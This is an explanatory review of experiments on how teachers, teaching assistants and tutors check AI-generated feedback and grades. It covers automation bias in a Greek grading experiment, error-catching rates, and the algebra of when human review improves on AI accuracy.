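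Borchers and colleagues found a similar rate of editing outside a single trial, in 1,349 AI comments on short answers from Tutoria, a feedback platform in Brazil that used GPT-4 and later DeepSeek-V3. The 117 teachers sent 77.8% of the comments unchanged. About half never edited one, and about a tenth edited at least two thirds of theirs. A few teachers supplied many more comments than the rest, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what a typical teacher does. When teachers did edit, they usually shortened the comment, from 48 words to 41 on average.

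Teachers may send an AI comment unchanged because it is good or because they are too busy to read it closely. Borchers and colleagues warn against treating acceptance as agreement. Their platform asked teachers to mark each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the AI wrote its feedback, which removed one source of error. Even so, one teacher replaced the AI's congratulations with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer."

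The design of the software may affect these rates as much as how carefully teachers review the feedback. FeedbackWriter sent no comment unless the TA acted, while a teacher using Tutoria could request a draft and send it with no further work.

A falling rate of corrections doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are getting careless. Michigan's TAs reversed an average of 4.7 of the tool's judgements on each first draft of the first essay and 0.7 on each first draft of the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to a clearer rubric, which they had refined with the instructors. The groups had swapped, so different TAs used the tool for the second essay. The drop therefore can't come from the same people growing tired of checking, but it could reflect differences between the two groups.

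### Wrong comments and missing ones

Some wrong comments almost certainly reached students in Michigan. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the accuracy of the final comments, and it rated 97.6% as accurate when TAs had AI suggestions and 96.0% when they did not, so the suggestions did not seem to add errors. But in a test sample, GPT-4.1's ratings differed from the researchers' own in 1.3% of cases, which is nearly as large as the 1.6-point difference between the two conditions.

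In the London trial, a person checked all the feedback before release and judged none of it inappropriate or harmful. The check was meant to prevent harm, and the paper gives no count of factual mistakes. The three experts in the homework trial also found no problems in the 105 AI-assisted comments they read, though with a sample that size the true rate of problems could still be as high as about 3%.

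These figures don't count comments the AI should have made but didn't. If the AI wrongly decides that a student has met a requirement, the TA sees no criticism to check, and the student may never hear about the gap. Michigan's TAs said that GPT-4o tended to be too strict and that they preferred this to leniency, because they could easily dismiss an unfair criticism. But if the AI wrongly approved a student's work, one TA said, "I might skip over something."

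The trial gives a rough idea of how many of the AI's errors the TAs missed. The expert disagreed with 15.4% of GPT-4o's rubric judgements, while the TAs reversed 11.3%. If the expert was always right and every reversal was correct, about 4% of the judgements were still wrong after review, or more than a quarter of the AI's errors. The real share could be quite different, because the two figures come from different sets of essays and the first relies on one expert. The TAs were well placed to catch errors because they had top grades in the course, a semester of training in giving feedback and weekly meetings to agree on standards, although none of this was training in how language models fail.

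Lu and colleagues treat the 88.7% agreement as evidence that GPT-4o's scores are accurate. However, the TAs could see the AI's judgement while making their own, so anchoring could have raised the figure. All the TAs said they made up their own minds first, but the researchers did not test this.

None of these trials compared students who received human-reviewed AI comments with students who received the same comments unreviewed, so they cannot show the effect of the review itself. Mahinpei and colleagues cite one earlier study in which TAs and AI together gave better feedback than either did alone. Lu and colleagues did not ask students how they felt about AI-assisted comments, so a loss of motivation like the one in Turkey could have gone unnoticed. Researchers did not plant wrong comments in any of these trials to see whether the TAs would catch them.

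## An experiment in which teachers checked deliberately wrong grades

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade beside it, then graded the work themselves. The wrong grade was always the same number, but about half the teachers read that a colleague had given it and the rest read that an AI grader had.

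Both groups saw the same number, so the experiment helps separate anchoring on any proposed grade from automation bias towards a grade proposed by a machine. It found signs of both, and its best-known result concerns the smaller effect.

### One exercise in four versions

Goulas and colleagues invited teachers through official school email lists, regional school boards and professional forums, and donated €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. The typical teacher finished the 21 questions in 7.2 minutes. Each teacher first graded a sample exercise, which the researchers used to measure how lenient that teacher was.

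Teachers then saw a five-part exercise in mathematics, science, Ancient Greek or Modern Greek, depending on their field. A list beside it showed whether each part was right or wrong. To work out the grade, a teacher only had to count the right answers. Four out of five was worth 8 out of 10, and one out of five was worth 2.

The proposed grade was always 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four parts were right, so the 5 was three points too low. In the lenient version, one part was right, so the 5 was three points too high. A computer randomly assigned each teacher to one of the four combinations of label and version.

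The experiment used "AI grader" only as a label, and no teacher used a working one. To make the exercises realistic, the researchers developed them with three educators, a psychologist and a communication specialist. They also had ChatGPT-4o grade the exercises and judged that the planted errors resembled its own.

The main outcome, which they call the grading fairness gap, is the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair grade:

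gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who accepts the proposed 5 has a gap of 3 in either version, and one who counts the right answers has a gap of 0. A teacher who raises the 5 in the harsh version to 7 has a gap of 1.

### What the AI label changed

The table shows the average gap for each group. The last column is the researchers' estimate of the difference between the two labels, adjusted for the teachers' county, subject, age, education, experience and other characteristics.

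| Error in the proposed grade | Colleague label | AI label | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.20 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair grade if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had proposed it. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22%, a figure most news reports repeat. They divided the adjusted difference of 0.30 by the colleague group's gap of 1.38. The raw averages differ by only about 14%. Adjustment is legitimate, but in a randomised experiment it should mainly make an estimate more precise, and here it increased the estimated effect by about half. The interval runs from about 8% to 36% of the colleague group's gap, so it includes both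 14% and 22%.

The effect is also small in practical terms. If it came entirely from teachers who left the 5 alone instead of giving the fair 8, an adjusted difference of 0.30 would mean about one extra teacher in ten leaving it alone, and the raw difference would mean about one in fifteen. *AI blind spot*, from Monash Business School at Megalokonomou's own university, says the AI label "substantially reduced the likelihood of correction", but the main outcome is an average distance, which does not show how many teachers changed the grade.

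When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but this estimate is more than twice as uncertain as the one for harsh grades. Its interval includes a difference of +0.30, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one it found for harsh grades, or one of the same size in the opposite direction.

The four averages also fit another explanation, that the AI label led teachers to mark slightly lower whether the proposed grade was too harsh or too lenient. Teachers who saw the label gave lower average marks in both versions, which put them further from the fair 8 in the harsh version and closer to the fair 2 in the lenient one. If they had simply trusted the AI's number more, their marks should have been further from the fair grade in both versions. The group that saw the label was also slightly stricter on the sample exercise, averaging 6.5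 against 6.7, but the adjusted estimate allows for this and is larger than the raw one.

Goulas and colleagues tested whether the harsh result depended on how they measured it. It held when they kept the sign of each gap, when they dropped grades that fell outside the range between the fair grade and the proposed side of the scale, and when they moved the fair grade up or down by a point. The last check addresses the objection that a fair grade is partly a matter of opinion. Some numbers differ slightly between the paper's text and its table, such as 1.586 in one and 1.584 in the other, but the differences don't affect any conclusion.

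### What the researchers registered in advance

Before the experiment began, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, publicly registered a simpler design than the one they later reported. They planned to put 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, and measure how close each teacher's grade came to the first grader's. The public part of the entry does not mention harsh and lenient versions or any subgroups, but another part is private.

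Changing the outcome measure made little difference. For any grade between 5 and 8, the distance from the 5 the first grader gave and the distance from the fair 8 add up to 3, so either distance determines the other.

Separating harsh errors from lenient ones matters much more. Averaged over both versions, the raw gap was almost the same under the colleague label (about 1.66 points) and the AI label (1.70), so the 22% figure depends on treating the two directions separately. There was a good reason to do that, since Goulas and colleagues point out that earlier studies of how people react to algorithms had not varied the direction of the error. But readers can't confirm from the public entry that the researchers planned this separation from the start.

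### How much of the error remained under either label

Teachers who saw the harsh grade labeled as a colleague's still ended up 1.38 points from the fair grade on average, which is 46% of the original three-point error. Under the AI label, 53% of the error remained. For lenient grades, 64% remained under the colleague label and 60% under the AI label. These shares are approximate because a few teachers may have gone past the fair grade or moved in the wrong direction. Even so, roughly half or more of a visible error remained after an experienced teacher checked the grade, under either label.

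If teachers had treated an AI's harsh grade exactly like a colleague's, the gap would have shrunk only from about 1.6 points to about 1.4. News coverage has mostly omitted this. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* does not mention the lenient version or the errors that remained when the grade was labeled as a colleague's.

Summaries have also misdescribed the lenient result. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well", and *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) repeats the phrase. Teachers did correct these mistakes by similar amounts under the two labels, but they left about 60% of the error in place under both. Goulas and colleagues also write that teachers' scepticism about lenient AI grades led them to "fully close the gap". This gap can only be the difference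 between the two labels, because the average teacher was still 1.8 points away from the fair grade.

The averages don't show how individual teachers graded. An average gap of 1.5 could mean that half of them accepted the 5 and half gave the fair grade, or that everyone gave a 6.5. In the first case half the teachers never really checked, while in the second they all checked but the 5 influenced their judgement. Goulas and colleagues describe clusters of grades at the "benchmark" and take them as proof of anchoring. But elsewhere they use "benchmark" to mean the fair grade, and a cluster there would show that teachers had corrected the error. The researchers have deposited the anonymised data, so anyone could settle this by counting how many teachers gave a 5.

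An AI grader might also produce these 5s if it bunched its scores in the middle of the scale, the most common fault in comparisons of AI and human scores. In the experiment, the proposed grade was 5 for exercises whose fair grades were 8 and 2. If most teachers gave a grade between the proposed one and the fair one, the average grades after review were about 2.6 points apart under the AI label and 2.7 under the colleague label, so review restored less than half of the six-point difference.

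### Is it anchoring?

Anchoring is the most likely reason that so much of the error remained, but the experiment can't establish this because no group of teachers graded the same exercises without a proposed grade. On their own, some teachers might have decided that the one wrong part was the most important and given a 7 where the checklist implied an 8. Others might have been unwilling to give any student a 2. The news site Silicon Canals points out that a general tendency to mark upward would bring grades closer to 8 in the harsh version and push them away from 2 in the lenient one. That could explain why teachers corrected lenient errors less.

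The choice of 5 makes the problem worse because it is the midpoint of the scale. Teachers who avoid very high and very low grades, or who carelessly pick something in the middle, would produce the same pattern as teachers anchored on the 5. Proposing a 9 for some exercises and a 1 for others would separate these explanations. Goulas and colleagues suggest varying the proposed grade and the size of the error in future experiments.

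Studies of human marking support the anchoring explanation. Garry, McCool and O'Neill (2005) tested it on politics exams in *Are Moderators Moderate?*. Moderators who could see the first mark changed it by less than two independent markers differed from each other. The researchers suggested that marking without seeing the first mark is more objective and reliable, though it costs much more to administer.

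For *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, Vidal Rodeiro had examiners re-mark scripts from the 2004 GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at about 16. The new marks agreed more closely with the original marks when the examiners could see the originals. In Classical Greek, the two marks for 16 scripts were far enough apart to need a decision by a principal examiner, and in every case the second examiner had not seen the first mark. Vidal Rodeiro suggests that the original examiner's notes may have helped the second examiner judge the script well, or that the original marks may simply have influenced the second examiner. Examiners marked five or six scripts an hour whether or not they could see the notes.

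*Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* tested how people forecast sports results at the 2024 Olympics. Unlike the Greek study, it had a comparison group, which saw no forecast. The other participants saw a deliberately high or low forecast from an AI or a human expert. These forecasts clearly pulled their estimates up or down, and the pull was only slightly stronger when the forecast was labelled as AI. Forecasting sports is far from grading, but the relative size of the two effects is similar to that in the Greek study. Two later trials of teachers' grading, registered as *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) and *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), include a group without AI support.

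### Which teachers followed the AI label

For harsh grades, the researchers also estimated the AI label's effect separately for different groups of teachers. The adjusted difference was 0.46 points for teachers under 51, 0.44 for those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 for humanities teachers and 0.49 for those who rated their own technological skills highly. The difference was small and could have been due to chance for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and maths teachers, and those less confident with technology. For lenient grades, the label made no detectable difference in any group.

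Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that those who promote AI in schools could be the worst at spotting its mistakes, but the data don't establish this. An effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the groups hardly differ, especially when each has only a few hundred teachers. Goulas and colleagues advise interpreting the differences between groups carefully because the intervals for some of these comparisons, including the one by age, overlap. Monash's accounts omit this caution.

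The technology measure is also weak. Teachers rated their own skills from −5 to 5, and the median was 4, so the split mostly separates teachers at the top of the scale from those just below it. The researchers also compared teachers by sex, experience, study abroad, school location and leniency, and found no significant differences. Testing so many splits makes it more likely that some differences will look important by chance.

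Goulas and colleagues suggest that humanities teachers may have deferred more because marking in their subjects leaves more room for judgement, which makes outside advice more influential. That could be true of essays, but in this task the list already classified every answer as right or wrong. Humanities and science teachers also graded different exercises, which could explain the difference.

### Whether teachers saw the harsh AI as competent

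After entering a grade, teachers rated the person or system that had proposed the grade of 5. They gave scores from −5 to 5 for its ability, good intent, fairness and sense of responsibility, and for how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues applied mediation analysis to these ratings to examine why the AI label had an effect.

The method splits the label's effect on the gap into an indirect part, which runs through a rating, and a direct part, which is the remainder. The researchers calculate the indirect part by multiplying how much the AI label changes the rating by how much the gap changes with each point of the rating among teachers who saw the same label. For example, if the AI label raised perceived ability by one point, and each extra point of perceived ability went with a gap 0.2 points larger, the indirect effect through ability would be 0.2.

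For harsh grades, the indirect effect was 0.218 through perceived ability and 0.143 through perceived responsibility. Goulas and colleagues report these as 73% and 47% of the total effect of 0.300. The paths through the other three ratings were too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers conclude that teachers accept a strict grade from an AI they see as competent and accountable.

The two shares add up to 120%, so they can't be separate parts of one effect. As Silicon Canals notes, the researchers estimated the paths one at a time, so they overlap. A teacher who thinks a grader is capable will usually also think it fair and responsible, and the ratings were closely related. The denominator used to calculate the shares is also doubtful. The direct and indirect effects in the paper's table add up to about 0.34 for every rating, and dividing by that total would lower the shares to about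 64% and 42%.

A more serious problem is that Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both the harsh and the lenient versions, although the difference was smaller in the harsh one. But when they explain the indirect effect, they write that the AI label went with higher perceived competence. Unless the statistical adjustments reversed the difference, the two statements can't both be true. And if the AI label lowered perceived ability, the indirect effect can be positive only if teachers who thought better of the grader corrected its harsh grade more fully, which is the opposite of deference.

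The ratings suggest a different explanation for the smaller difference. Teachers' opinion of a human colleague depended on whether the error was harsh or lenient, while their opinion of the AI stayed about the same. Across both labels, the average ability rating was lower for harsh grades (0.67) than for lenient ones (1.03). Together, these results suggest that teachers thought less of a colleague who was too strict but did not hold strictness against the AI. This could make a harsh grade from a colleague easier to overrule, though it does not show that teachers admired strictness in the AI.

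The order of the questions also limits what the ratings can explain. Teachers rated the grader after choosing their own grade, and those who had just let a mark stand had a reason to think well of whoever gave it, so their deference might have caused the rating. The researchers chose this order because rating the grader first could have influenced the grade, and they call the analysis suggestive evidence about the teachers' reasons. They propose experiments that vary what teachers know about a grader, such as its record of accuracy, and measure whether they overrule it less.

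### Stated distrust and actual grades

At the end of the survey, teachers answered general questions about AI. Nearly half (48%) used tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly to prepare lessons, and 26% had never tried them. Their answers on whether AI can grade fairly averaged 0.03 on a scale from −5 to 5, almost exactly neutral. Their willingness to let it grade averaged −1.03, and their answers on whether this would be ethical averaged −1.33.

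Megalokonomou told Dolan that the most surprising finding was the gap between these opinions and the teachers' behavior: "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way." But the opinions are averages over everyone, and the extra deference appeared only for harsh grades. A teacher can also doubt that AI should grade students and still accept a particular grade that looks reasonable.

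Among the comments teachers left in an open comment box, three quarters of those with reservations concerned students' individual circumstances that an AI would not know about, such as illness, learning difficulties or an abusive home. Goulas and colleagues conclude that making AI more accurate would not overcome these objections. The comments also raise a question about the experiment's fair grade, because teachers who are used to adjusting marks for a student's circumstances may not regard the checklist total as the only fair answer, even when they know nothing about the student.

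### How far the result carries over to real grading

The task was far easier than real marking. A teacher with an AI grader has to read an essay, apply a rubric and decide whether the proposed score is reasonable, usually without a list of which parts are right. Goulas and colleagues say they made the task easy on purpose, because when the right answer is visible, a difference between the labels must come from teachers' willingness to overrule the source rather than from difficulty in finding the error.

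This defence works for the effect of the label, but it limits what the experiment shows about catching errors. The teachers did not need subject knowledge, marking experience or any knowledge of how language models fail. The paper's title is a question about why experts miss AI's errors, but some of these teachers may have noticed the error and chosen to correct only part of it. Goulas and colleagues also argue that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to catch subtle ones. They are more careful in their discussion of limits, where they write that ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness could make teachers either rely more on AI or judge more independently.

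Each teacher graded only one exercise with a proposed grade. In practice, a teacher reviews a whole class's work and may see an AI grader make the same mistake several times. The teacher may then learn to watch for it, or may get used to accepting the AI's scores. Megalokonomou acknowledged this limitation to Dolan, saying that a single controlled task isolates the effect but leaves out repeated use over time. Also, no real student received the grade, and the charity donation did not depend on accuracy. Teachers may take more care over their own students' work, so the experiment could overestimate the share of the error that would remain in practice. It could also underestimate that share, because real errors are harder to see.

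All the teachers worked in ordinary day schools in Greece. Their average age was 49, compared with 40 for Greek teachers generally, and 8% had a doctorate, compared with about 2%. Goulas and colleagues say the findings may apply most directly to relatively senior Greek teachers. They argue the pattern may extend to other countries, because teachers everywhere now use automated recommendations and few have training in checking them. That is plausible, but no replication elsewhere supports it yet.

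A label also leaves out most of what a real AI grader gives a teacher, such as comments and a justification for the score, and a teacher may already have an opinion of how accurate the product is. A fluent justification could make a wrong grade more persuasive, or expose the error if it contradicts the student's work. Teachers' associations with the words "AI grader" will also change with experience. Goulas and colleagues accept that attitudes are changing, but reply that they were testing a more basic ability, whether teachers can monitor and correct an AI's output when they see it.

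The researchers recommend designing AI tools to signal competence and accountability, so that teachers examine AI grades as critically as they would a colleague's. This fits poorly with their own explanation, because if teachers accept a harsh AI grade because the AI seems competent, a tool that seems more competent should lead them to accept more of its errors. And since teachers left about half of a colleague's harsh error in place, the same scrutiny of AI grades would still leave many students with the wrong grade.

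Their other main recommendation is training, and Megalokonomou is developing a programme for teachers. "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong," she told Monash University, arguing that teachers need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The Greek experiment did not compare teachers with and without such training, so it could not test whether the training helps.

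## Experiments comparing trained and untrained reviewers

The Greek teachers checked only wrong grades, so a teacher who rejected everything the AI proposed would have looked like an excellent reviewer. In ordinary marking, many of an AI grader's proposals are acceptable, and a reviewer can introduce errors by changing them. Researchers can measure both mistakes, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, only by giving reviewers a mix of the two. A few experiments in education have done so, with participants who had different amounts of training in teaching or marking. This training did not cover checking AI, so even the experienced participants were lay reviewers of AI output.

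### Judging tutors' praise

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, ran an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University with 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website where the public can take part in studies. Participants read messages that tutors had written to a student who had just solved a maths problem, and decided whether each one was effective praise. Effective praise is sincere and specific, and credits the student's effort instead of talent, so "good job" doesn't qualify. The task is closer to checking one line of a rubric than to marking an essay.

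Two senior tutors had labelled 216 such messages, and a learning scientist had settled their disagreements. With guidelines and four labelled examples in its prompt, GPT-4 matched these labels on 88% of the other messages. For the experiment, Chen and colleagues picked messages so that GPT-4's label was right on 16 of every 20. Each participant took a short lesson on effective praise and then judged five sets of 20 messages. One set came without AI, one with only GPT-4's label, and three with the label plus a written explanation, highlighted phrases or both.

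| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's label | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong when the AI's label was wrong | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong when the AI's label was right | 20.6% | 13.4% |

The tutors rejected more of the AI's wrong advice than the online participants did, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, which was four times as common. Per 100 judgements with the bare label, the tutors let through 13.2 of the AI's errors and added 16.5 of their own, while the online participants let through 15.1 and added 10.7. The online participants' higher accuracy with the bare label could be due to chance, but across all five sets they averaged 74.7% against the tutors' 71.2%, a statistically significant difference.

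People with AI advice were more accurate than people without it, but both groups stayed below the AI's 80% accuracy in every set. The best result was 76.8%, from online participants who saw both kinds of explanation. Chen and colleagues say that novices gained more from the advice than tutors did, but the difference was not significant in their test (p = 0.34).

They also call the result a paradox of expertise, but this overstates the tutors' expertise on this task, because without AI they were no more accurate than the online participants. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 against 39, and the two groups may have differed in motivation. The tutors may have trusted their own judgement more than the online participants did, even though it was no better.

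*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that experts tend to discount even superior advice, while novices tend to follow poor advice. The paper itself counts people as experts if they rate their own expertise highly, regardless of their qualifications. The tendency to discount good advice also appears among people with proven skill. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), expert players of a competitive question-answering game missed out on correct AI advice in 3.9% of opportunities, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7%.

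Experienced teachers do not always mark close to an expert standard. In *Judgment accuracy in experienced versus student teachers*, Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021) had 36 experienced teachers and 47 student teachers judge essays by learners of English. The experienced teachers were harsher than the student teachers, and both groups were harsher than expert raters and a scoring program. A harsh teacher who overrules an accurate AI grader will usually move the score further from the expert one.

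### Mistakes that people made without the AI

The error rates of 66.0% for tutors and 75.5% for online participants overstate blind trust, because they count every wrong answer on messages that GPT-4 also got wrong, and many people would have got those messages wrong anyway. In the set without AI, the tutors erred on 51.6% of them and the online participants on 53.6%, about the rate expected from guessing. The wrong label therefore added about 14 percentage points for the tutors and 22 for the online participants.

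Chen and colleagues also report average over-reliance across all five sets, including the one with no AI advice to rely on. Leaving that set out raises the averages from 66.0% to 69.6% for tutors and from 74.4% to 79.6% for online participants.

The errors people made when working alone also explain why review helped so little. On messages that GPT-4 labelled correctly, unaided participants erred only about a quarter of the time, so the AI and the people tended to find the same messages difficult. Review works best when a person can easily see the AI's mistakes, as with the schoolchildren's answers about Rose's character that GPT-4 misjudged but human raters scored almost identically. Some of the difficult messages may also have had debatable labels, since the two senior tutors sometimes disagreed.

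Three of the four wrong labels in each set rejected effective praise, and one approved ineffective praise. GPT-4's published results on the full collection imply that it wrongly approved about 18 messages and wrongly rejected about 7. If so, the experiment mostly showed participants GPT-4's less common kind of error. Teaching assistants in the Michigan trial found unfair criticism easy to dismiss and worried more about missing a wrong approval, so the more common kind might have been harder to catch.

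### When review improves on the AI

For a yes-or-no judgement, a little algebra shows whether a reviewer helps. Let a be the share of answers that the AI gets right, d the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer overrules, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer overrules. After review, the share of right answers is:

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

The first term is the right answers that the reviewer leaves alone. The second is the wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, because with only two possible answers, overruling a wrong one always produces the right one. Without review, accuracy would simply be a. Subtracting a leaves (1 − a)d − af, so review helps only when:

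(1 − a)d > af

When the tutors saw only the AI's label, they overruled 34.0% of wrong labels and 20.6% of right ones. The AI was right 80% of the time, so the tutors gained 0.2 × 34.0 = 6.8 percentage points of accuracy and lost 0.8 × 20.6 = 16.5. This lowered accuracy from 80% to 70.3%, which matches the experiment's result. To break even while catching as many errors, they could have overruled at most 8.5% of the right labels. The online participants caught 24.5% of the errors, so they could have overruled at most about 6% of the right labels, but they overruled 13.4%.

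The table gives the largest share of the AI's right answers that a reviewer can overrule before doing more harm than good. This share shrinks quickly as the AI gets better.

| AI accuracy | Reviewer catches 24.5% of errors | Reviewer catches 34% of errors | Reviewer catches every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16.3% | 22.7% | 66.7% |
| 70% | 10.5% | 14.6% | 42.9% |
| 80% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 25.0% |
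| 90% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

As an AI grader becomes more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct grades that they might wrongly change. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who corrects a third of its errors must leave more than 98% of its correct grades unchanged to improve overall accuracy. Few teachers mark that consistently, given how often two competent markers disagree.

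Equivalently, reviewers improve on the AI's accuracy only if d/f is greater than a/(1 − a). If the AI is 80% accurate, they must be more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, both groups were only 1.6 to 2.1 times as likely to do so, whatever the AI displayed beside its label. Reviewers like these would improve only an AI that is less than roughly 62% to 68% accurate. This assumes that they would overrule at the same rates whatever the AI's accuracy, which is doubtful, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

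The calculation is more complicated for essay scores because a teacher who changes a wrong 2 might pick another wrong score, which does not count as a correction but may still be closer to the right one. A department could still estimate d and f by taking essays that two teachers had already scored without seeing the AI's marks and having a third teacher review the AI's scores.

### Rare but serious errors

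A reviewer can lower accuracy and still be useful, because accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose an AI grader makes the right pass-or-fail decision on 98 essays out of 100, and one of its two errors fails an excellent essay, so the student loses a place on a course. A teacher corrects that error, misses the other and wrongly changes three correct decisions on borderline essays. Accuracy drops from 98% to 96%, but the worst mistake has been fixed.

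Review is worthwhile when it prevents more harm than it causes. This is true when (1 − a)dC > afc, where a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, d is the share of its wrong answers that reviewers correct, f is the share of its right answers that reviewers spoil, C is the harm a corrected error would have done, and c is the harm done by spoiling a right answer. For review to be worthwhile with the tutors who saw only the AI's label, the AI's errors would have to be at least 2.4 times as harmful as the errors the tutors introduced. That is plausible if the AI's errors are large and the reviewers' are borderline, but not if both are off by one point on a rubric.

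In every 100 judgements, the tutors stopped 1.9 more of the AI's errors than the online participants did, but introduced 5.8 more of their own. They were the better reviewers only if an AI error that gets through does about three times as much harm as one a reviewer introduces. Chen and colleagues did not record how serious any error was, so their data can't settle this. A school could settle it by reporting the catch rate for grades that are wrong by two or more levels separately from the rate for smaller errors.

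### Written explanations and highlighting

Most AI graders give reasons with their scores so that teachers can check the reasoning. Chen and colleagues' results cast doubt on how well teachers can do this. The table shows how often participants made errors when the label was wrong and when it was right.

| What the AI showed | Tutors, label wrong | Tutors, label right | Online participants, label wrong | Online participants, label right |
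|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 66.0% | 20.6% | 75.5% | 13.4% |
| Label and highlighting | 65.4% | 20.2% | 79.2% | 9.9% |
| Label and written explanation | 75.0% | 15.6% | 79.7% | 11.5% |
| All three | 71.8% | 16.0% | 83.9% | 8.3% |

Written explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice, and both effects were statistically significant (p = 0.004). Highlighting had no reliable effect on either. Neither kind of explanation reliably changed accuracy, because the explanations mainly changed how often people deferred to the AI and did little to help them tell right labels from wrong ones.

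Highlighting may be less persuasive than a written explanation because it directs the reviewer back to the tutor's own words, while an explanation gives reasons to accept the AI's answer. This is a guess, as the experiment did not test why the two differed.

Explanations also took time to read. Tutors spent an average of 5.9 seconds on a message with the bare label and 6.7 seconds without AI, but between 10 and 12 seconds with any explanation. The online participants showed the same pattern. Explanations thus removed the time saving that draws teachers to AI grading. Chen and colleagues note that tired or busy teachers might skip the explanations, which the experiment could not show.

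An experiment outside education helps explain why a display can raise accuracy without making errors easier to detect. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people assess the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, which improved their accuracy because the advice was usually right. The same deference would lower accuracy if the AI were less accurate than the people using it.

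Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. They followed the AI's overall advice more when the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had designed the study so that agreement did not make the advice more accurate. Separate rubric scores could mislead teachers in the same way. If an AI grader gives an essay a 4 each for argument, evidence and organisation based on one general impression, a teacher could mistake the matching scores for three independent judgements.

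Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations to the AI's predictions improved it no further. A justification may still help a student understand why an essay got a 3, but the evidence that it helps people catch errors is weak.

### Novices and experienced teachers scoring essays

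An earlier study, *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), reported more encouraging results. Ten trainee teachers in Beijing with no grading experience and five experienced English teachers each scored 50 essays by Chinese high school students. They could then revise their scores after seeing an AI system's scores, explanations and confidence ratings. The system used a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B that had been further trained on marked essays. Llama 3 8B is a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

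The researchers measured agreement (QWK) with the scores experienced teachers gave the essays in the original exam. The AI alone reached 0.73.

| | Before seeing the AI's scores | After seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that AI feedback raised novices to expert level, because the novices' 0.66 was not significantly different from the experienced teachers' 0.71 (p = 0.27). With ten people in one group and five in the other, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The novices in this comparison also had AI feedback, while the experienced teachers did not. When both groups had it, the experienced teachers were still ahead by 0.11, down from 0.19 when neither did.

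The novices also agreed less with the original marks after reviewing the AI's scores than they would have by copying them, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Only the experienced teachers did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone, and their improvement of 0.06 was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). That p-value matches a test that treats the two rounds of scores as coming from different people. A test that compared each teacher's own two rounds would normally be more sensitive, so the improvement may be more reliable than it looks, though five teachers is a very small sample.

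Nobody scored the essays a second time without seeing the AI's feedback, so some of the gain could have come from taking another look. The experienced teachers said the system saved them time, but this was their impression from a questionnaire. Xiao and colleagues call the experiment a pilot and say further work should find out when unreliable feedback misleads people.

### Later studies with graduate students and trainee teachers

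In *Enhancing graduate students' evaluative skills through AI-supported collaborative marking* (Wu, Goh and colleagues, 2026), the markers were master's students in education at Hubei University in China. The researchers gave a DeepSeek model about 110,000 words on marking standards, drawn partly from earlier marking cases, which it consulted before answering. An experienced lecturer supplied the reference marks, out of 100.

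In a first comparison on 121 research papers, students marking their own work were off by an average of 4.2 marks, DeepSeek without the store by 5.7, and DeepSeek with the store by 2.1. The researchers then had 12 students mark 60 of the papers alone and 12 others mark the same papers with the improved system. The average error was 3.3 marks for students working alone and 1.2 for those using the AI. This suggests that students and the AI together (1.2) did better than the AI alone (2.1), though the two figures come from different sets of papers.

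Wu and colleagues also studied the chat logs of the 12 students who worked with the AI. Students in their second year or later planned, checked and revised in a more orderly way, while first-year students relied more on trial and error. Experience may change how people review in a similar way, but 12 students are too few to establish this.

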